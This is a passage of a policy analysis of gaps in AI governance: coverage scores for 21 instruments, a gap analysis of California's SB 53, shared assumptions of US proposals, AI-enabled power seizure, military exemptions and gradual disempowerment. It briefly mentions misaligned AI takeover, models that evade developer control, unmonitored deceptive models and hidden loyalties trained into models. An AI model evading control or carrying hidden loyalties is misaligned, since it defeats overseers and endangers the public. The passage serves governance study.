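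How quickly thresholds become outdated is the easiest question to settle. Each year, a public laboratory could measure the least computation it needs to reproduce a fixed set of capabilities, including a few dangerous ones under secure conditions, and record how soon an open-weight model matches them. Two or three years of results would greatly narrow the present range of estimates, which runs from 1.7-fold to 60-fold. If the rate is near the low end, yearly updates could keep a threshold useful for most of a decade. If it is near the high end, a threshold would be out of date before the legislature met again.

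## What would stay uncovered if every rule were obeyed

If regulators could check everything developers told them, and every company and government obeyed the rules that apply to it, the remaining danger would come from things the rules do not mention and from people they exempt.

If the rules cover a share *c* of the total danger and remove a fraction *e* of what they cover, 1 − *c* × *e* of the danger remains. Perfect compliance can at best raise *e* to 1, which leaves 1 − *c*. Rules that cover 70 per cent of the danger would leave at least 30 per cent of it, even if everyone obeyed them. To cut the total danger to a tenth, the rules have to cover at least 90 per cent of it. Nobody can measure *c* directly, but researchers have compared the text of existing rules with lists of what could go wrong.

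### Scoring the rules as written

In 2026 one analyst scored 21 governance instruments, chosen for their prominence, geographic spread and relevance to frontier AI. They included the EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration (a statement that governments signed at the UK's 2023 AI summit) and the safety frameworks of leading developers. The analyst checked each instrument against 29 kinds of risk, which makes 609 combinations, and scored every combination from 0 to 3:

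- 0 if the instrument does not mention the risk
- 1 if it mentions the risk but asks nobody to do anything
- 2 if it contains specific requirements or recommended practices
- 3 if it adds some means of enforcement, such as audits, penalties or licences

The mean score was 0.64. The analyst then sorted the risks into eight groups. Of the 168 combinations, 58 per cent scored 0 and 30 per cent scored 1. Only 2 per cent reached 3, nearly all of them in the EU AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Eleven of the 29 kinds of risk had almost no coverage anywhere. These include deceptive models that nobody is monitoring for, an AI crisis that crosses borders, and the loss of skills that people hand over to machines.

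The table gives mean scores for five of the eight groups.

| Group of risks | All 21 instruments | Anthropic's framework | Google DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Governance and institutions | 0.85 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

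The companies' voluntary frameworks scored higher on alignment than the EU AI Act, which got 1.3. The analyst's explanation is that institutions write rules that suit the tools they already have. Developers already test their models, so they can easily write a policy about testing. Dealing with job losses would require labour ministries, schools and welfare systems to act together, and no company is likely to write binding rules that limit its own market power.

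These scores are one person's reading of the texts, and they do not measure whether a provision works. The averages can also mislead. A danger that all 21 instruments mentioned without requiring anything would average 1.0, while a danger that one binding law dealt with completely and the other 20 instruments ignored would average only 3 ÷ 21, or about 0.14.

If everyone obeyed every rule, the difference between a 2 and a 3 would disappear, because penalties would be unnecessary. The 88 per cent of combinations that require nothing would still matter, but that figure overstates the gap, since a risk covered by a binding law need not also appear in a declaration. The eleven neglected risks are firmer evidence of a gap, because no instrument makes up for what the others leave out.

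Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates the law, SB 53, against ten principles for governing AI, using a four-level scale starting at 0. SB 53 does not reach the top level on any of the principles.

| Rating | Principles | Examples of what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (partial) | Security, transparency, cooperation | A duty to stage simulated attacks; any check that readers understand what companies disclose |
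| 1 (vague) | Safety, accountability, governance, human-centred design, reliability | A ban on releasing dangerous models; independent audits; a dedicated regulator; a working shutdown switch |
| 0 (absent) | Data stewardship, explainability | Rules on where training data comes from; any duty to explain how a model reaches its answers |

Stanford Law School concludes that the law requires companies to disclose their intentions, but that addressing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. The vetoed SB 1047 would have done better on safety, accountability and governance by banning some releases and requiring audits and a regulatory board.

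The ten principles are broad, and some gaps in compliance have little to do with catastrophe. A company that keeps poor records of its training data may infringe copyright without endangering anyone's life. Even a perfect rating would leave some risks uncovered, because the principles mostly concern how a company builds and runs its systems. A company could explain its model fully, pass every audit and keep a shutdown switch, yet its chief executive could still use the model to take control of a country.

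### What the proposals take for granted

Proposals stronger than SB 53 share some of its gaps. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a 2025 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mina Narayanan (not Arvind Narayanan, who argues against licensing), Ji and colleagues examined five American proposals. The five are OpenAI's 2023 statement of its own approach, the "Zero Trust AI Governance" plan from three civil society groups, a paper by 24 scholars on regulating frontier AI, SB 1047, and a framework by four US senators.

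They asked why, what, who and how each proposal would govern, then worked out what would have to be true for it to succeed.

| Assumption | Proposals that make it, out of five |
|---|---|
| Standards for safety and risk management are necessary | 5 |
| Developers, users and governments need to share information | 5 |
| Companies' disclosures about development are useful | 5 |
| Governments have the talent for technical work such as setting standards | 4 |
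| Independent auditors exist and have enough capacity and access | 4 |
| Developers can turn general guidance into practice | 4 |
| Governments should do most of the overseeing | 4 |
| Frameworks for reporting incidents are necessary | 3 |

The proposals agree much less about which techniques work. For example, only two or three rely on preventing the theft of models, or on tracing a harm back to the AI system that caused it. The scholars and the senators want licences, but SB 1047 did not include them.

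Narayanan and colleagues recommend investing in the shared assumptions because doing so would make several policies easier to carry out. They also warn that some of the assumptions are not yet true, since auditors often lack independence and few organisations have adopted a standard way of reporting incidents. Full compliance would not solve this, because a company can hire the auditor the law requires and still get a poor audit.

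The brief considers whether governments have the capacity to oversee AI, but none of its shared assumptions addresses whether they would do so in good faith. A licence does not protect the public if the authority that grants it serves someone trying to seize power. OpenAI's proposal has a similar problem, since it makes the company its own main overseer. The civil society plan comes closest to dealing with private power, because it would have the Federal Trade Commission intervene in the structure of the AI industry.

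### Policies that help under most strategies

Some researchers start with the dangers and then work out which rules would address them. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compare nine broad visions of how the world could get safely through the arrival of powerful AI. The visions differ in how much governments are involved, how centralised AI development is and how the major powers relate to one another. The researchers subjectively rate each vision's feasibility and its effect on three risks: a takeover by misaligned AI, a war that grows out of competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group.

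SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk overlaps with the first of these, since it includes a model that evades its developer's control. It covers war and concentrated power only when they involve one of the listed acts.

Delaney and colleagues find that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost every vision. This makes sense because theft can undo any developer's restraint. The value of increasing the American lead over China depends much more on the vision, and looks lower in those that try to preserve a balance of power between states. Which vision looks best depends on disputed facts, such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change relations between countries.

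*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three strategies more simply, and the best choice again depends on facts nobody yet knows. The table is based on this paper.

| Strategy | When it looks best | Main drawback or advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative development | There is plenty of time and alignment is fairly easy | Carries the least risk of its own and keeps the most options open |
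| Strategic advantage for one side | Time is short or alignment is moderately hard, and cooperation looks unlikely | Carries the most risk of its own |
| Global moratorium | Alignment is very hard or time is extremely short | Is the hardest to achieve |

Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* offers twenty policy options for Europe that perform well across all five of its scenarios. Choosing only such measures is a way to deal with uncertainty, but they may not help very much in any scenario. Suppose three scenarios are equally likely and start with the same level of risk. One policy cuts the risk by 10 per cent in each, and another cuts it by 60 per cent in one and does nothing in the other two. The second policy reduces the risk twice as much on average.

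Cybersecurity keeps outsiders away from a model, but it does not restrain the people who control the model, and it makes their control more exclusive.

### Seizing power with obedient systems

A coup normally needs a lot of people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to run their offices and engineers have to maintain the networks, and any of them can refuse or warn someone. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing something that stops it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If AI systems replaced all but 20 of them, the chance would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. People influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but a plot that needs few helpers is much less likely to be stopped by one of them.

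*Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025), a book about democracy in the age of AI, has a chapter called "The end of implicit guardrails". A ruler's need for willing helpers is a good example of such a guardrail, because it limits rulers even where the constitution does not. Bostrom's AI police force would remove this guardrail and free a ruler from the fear of revolt.

Solving alignment would not remove this danger, because a reliably obedient model is more useful to a plotter than an unreliable one. The plotter also doesn't have to be a politician. *The AI power paradox* describes the creators of AI as geopolitical actors themselves, whose technology threatens states' position as the world's main powers.

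A coup would break the law, but its organisers could obey every AI rule in the years before it. A company could hold a licence, publish a framework and pass its audits until regulators could no longer enforce the rules against it. A government could also take a slower route by changing the law. A leader could take emergency powers, replace officials with AI systems and weaken the courts, with each step legal at the time.

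SB 53 would not cover much of this even if the company followed it exactly. If the chief executive ordered the company's model to attack a parliament's computers and watched it do so, the model would be under human oversight and would not have evaded anyone's control. The attack would therefore fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

Further rules could deal with a good part of the company's side of the problem:

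- Developers would have to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including their own executives, and auditors would test this from staff accounts.
- Several people in separate parts of the company would have to approve any use of a model without those refusals.
- An outside body would keep records of the most sensitive internal uses.
- Auditors would look for hidden loyalties that someone had trained into a model.
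- Whistleblower protection would cover every employee, where SB 53 protects only some safety staff.

The page for IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* also lists a proposal for a common standard for reporting the risks of internal use under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. This standard could help with the third measure above. Companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them, so the reports would be most useful if they included who could command the model and what those people had used it for.

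The refusal rule is the hardest to get right. A model would have to distinguish a coup from a police operation or an aggressive election campaign, and anyone who holds the weights could train the refusals away. Records and shared approval are probably more dependable protection because they do not rely on the model's judgement.

These measures work less well against a government, because it receives the reports and appoints the regulators. Only institutions the government does not control could bind it, such as courts and a legislature with their own technical staff and access to the records. Overlapping authorities would also help. As long as California, New York, Illinois and the EU each receive reports, someone who captured one office could not hide everything from the others. A single federal regulator would be more efficient but easier to capture.

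Fisher looks for answers in the design of democracy, with chapters on upgrading it and on "superchecks and superbalances". This approach fits the problem better than another duty for developers. Its weakness is that the executive would be among those who have to approve new limits on executive power.

### Military projects that the rules exempt

Governments usually exempt their armed forces from rules for AI. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever develops them. SB 53 exempts lawful activity of the federal government, and Trager and colleagues' certification scheme covers only civilian AI. Military AI remains subject to the laws of war, but these mainly govern how armies fight, so they give civilian regulators no authority over which AI systems a defence ministry may train.

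The size of this gap depends on who trains the most capable models. When companies build them for ordinary customers and sell a version to armies, civilian rules apply to the original. If a government moved the work into a secret national laboratory, the same training run could fall outside those rules. Strict civilian rules might encourage the move, because a company that could not get a licence and a government that wanted the model would both have a reason to start an exempt project.

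Suppose civilian development accounts for 80 per cent of the danger and military development, which the rules don't cover, accounts for the rest. If the rules remove nine tenths of the civilian danger, 28 per cent of the original total remains, most of it military. If development shifted until civilian and military work each accounted for half the danger, the same rules would leave 55 per cent, even if everyone still obeyed them.

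Governments have a strong motive to keep the exemption. In its National Security Strategy, the Trump administration wrote that AI "will decide the future of military power", a line quoted in *AI and Grand Strategy*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS asks whether AI might instead reward a strategy of restraint, but officials who share the administration's view are unlikely to let a civilian agency refuse their own project a licence.

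A legislature could still narrow the gap at home by requiring the armed forces to test their models for dangerous behaviour, report incidents to a committee with security clearance and accept inspectors from outside the chain of command. The public would see very little of this. These requirements could prevent accidents, including those caused by the kind of hidden risk that Bostrom illustrates with the Castle Bravo bomb, but they would not stop a race between states.

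In an essay on how institutions adapt to AI, Dafoe (2022) says that security competition between great powers is among the hardest dynamics to govern and can create existential risks. He thinks the world may eventually need strong and competent global institutions to avoid the worst of these risks, and that building them would be an unprecedented challenge. Both the draft halt agreement and Plan A rely on counting chips to meet this challenge. That could work for military projects too, but only if states declared the sites they least want foreigners to see.

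One institution is unlikely to do all of this. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), the early search for a single global AI body faded within a year, as many people came to expect overlapping institutions for particular uses and effects of AI. For military AI, one body might count chips while another handles accidents.

The second task is much easier. IAPS proposes a dialogue between the United States and China on AI risks and incidents, drawing on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea. The channel Washington announced in September 2026 could become something similar.

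There are also practical reasons to keep military AI out of ordinary regulation. An EU law that covered national armies might never have passed, and a civilian regulator would struggle to examine secret weapons. But someone still has to negotiate the separate agreement on military AI, or the temporary exemption will become permanent.

### Losing influence through lawful use

People could also lose control of their societies without a coup, a war or a disobedient machine. The idea, which researchers call gradual disempowerment, is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and politicians need votes. A possible sequence runs like this:

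1. Companies replace workers with AI systems that are cheaper and better, and competitors have to follow.
2. Workers lose bargaining power. Governments come to depend for revenue on the owners of AI systems.
3. Agencies use AI to draft rules, decide claims and police the streets, so they need fewer people who might object.
4. Voters rely on AI systems for their information, and find it harder to judge what their government is doing.
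5. When people want to change course, the institutions can no longer work without the systems, and those with the power to act profit from leaving things as they are.

Each decision to hand work over to AI may be legal and even sensible. If organisations gave AI systems a tenth of the remaining human decisions every year, after 20 years people would make only about 12 per cent of the decisions they make now (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). A reviewer who looked at any single year would see a modest change.

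Nearly every measure in current law needs a specific event or model to examine, and a loss of influence caused by many models together may involve neither. SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident. An audit would find that the company had kept its promises, and a licensing authority would approve each model because it was safe on its own. In the 2026 scoring of 21 instruments, the two groups that include such harms had the lowest average scores.

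The analyst behind those scores suggests further rules modelled on banking, where regulators watch the stability of the whole system as well as individual banks. Companies would report when AI replaced more than a set number of workers, and an authority would track how much of the economy depended on a few suppliers. These rules would at least make a slow change visible, but how much change is too much would remain a political question.

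A law could also reserve some decisions for people, such as prison sentences or the use of force, but the human role could become a formality. An official who has to approve 1,000 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. Stanford Law School notes that SB 53 does not address automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion) or fatigue among the people supervising AI systems. For human review to be meaningful, the law would also have to limit how many decisions each official handles.

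Most of the remedies lie outside AI policy. Tax and ownership rules could spread the income from AI, so that governments and companies still depended on a broad public. Competition law could stop a few firms from becoming indispensable, as "Zero Trust AI Governance", from a coalition of civil society groups, proposes. Both would need to take effect while voters still had enough influence to insist on them.

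Douglas (2025), in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, suggests using AI to strengthen that influence. He argues that almost nobody wants the world to end, so if people destroy it, it will be because they failed to understand what was happening, coordinate and steer institutions. A sufficiently competent society could avoid most disasters of its own making, though the level of competence required could be high. AI tools that improve public debate and negotiation might help society reach that level without anyone having to build an aligned superintelligence.

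Good advice from AI does not by itself solve a collective action problem. Douglas is right that ignorance and poor coordination make such problems worse, but to solve them, AI tools would have to help people make binding agreements as well as understand their situation.

Others would say that lawful use of AI needs no remedy. People have handed work to machines for centuries and kept their political rights, and many would happily let a good system do their accounts or diagnose their illnesses. Kapoor and Narayanan, who see AI as a normal technology, would leave much of the adjustment to ordinary institutions. This reply is strong as long as those institutions still answer to the public. Earlier machines replaced some workers, but they did not replace officials, soldiers and journalists at the same time.

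The disagreement could become easier to settle as agencies adopt AI, because observers could see whether agencies can stop using a system when voters or courts tell them to. An agency that can return to human staff within a few months has kept its independence. If it has to ask for an exemption because nobody remembers how to do the work, the critics' reassurance looks much weaker.

### How much to ask of AI regulation

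One can reasonably argue that other institutions should handle these dangers. *Liberty by Design* separates AI policy, which tries to ensure that people create AI safely, from the question of how to govern a society of humans and machines afterwards. An AI regulator that also had to prevent coups, restrain armies and protect people's place in the economy would need powers that no single agency should have. It would also do its original job worse, since the staff who can examine a frontier model know little about tax or military command.

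The division of responsibility works only if the other institutions know the job is theirs and can do it. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* calls for technical expertise throughout government, and the dangers here suggest why that expertise should not stay in one office. A judge needs it to examine the logs of a police system, a tax authority needs it to see where automated income goes, and a defence committee needs it to check what the generals report.

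Some of these protections cannot be left until afterwards. Once a ruler has an obedient AI police force, a legislature is in a poor position to regulate it. Licensing gives governments a chance to act earlier. They could make approval depend on who may command the system, who sees the records and which courts can order a change. The AI regulator would then have to refuse any system that the other institutions had no means of checking, but it would not have to run the country's constitution itself.
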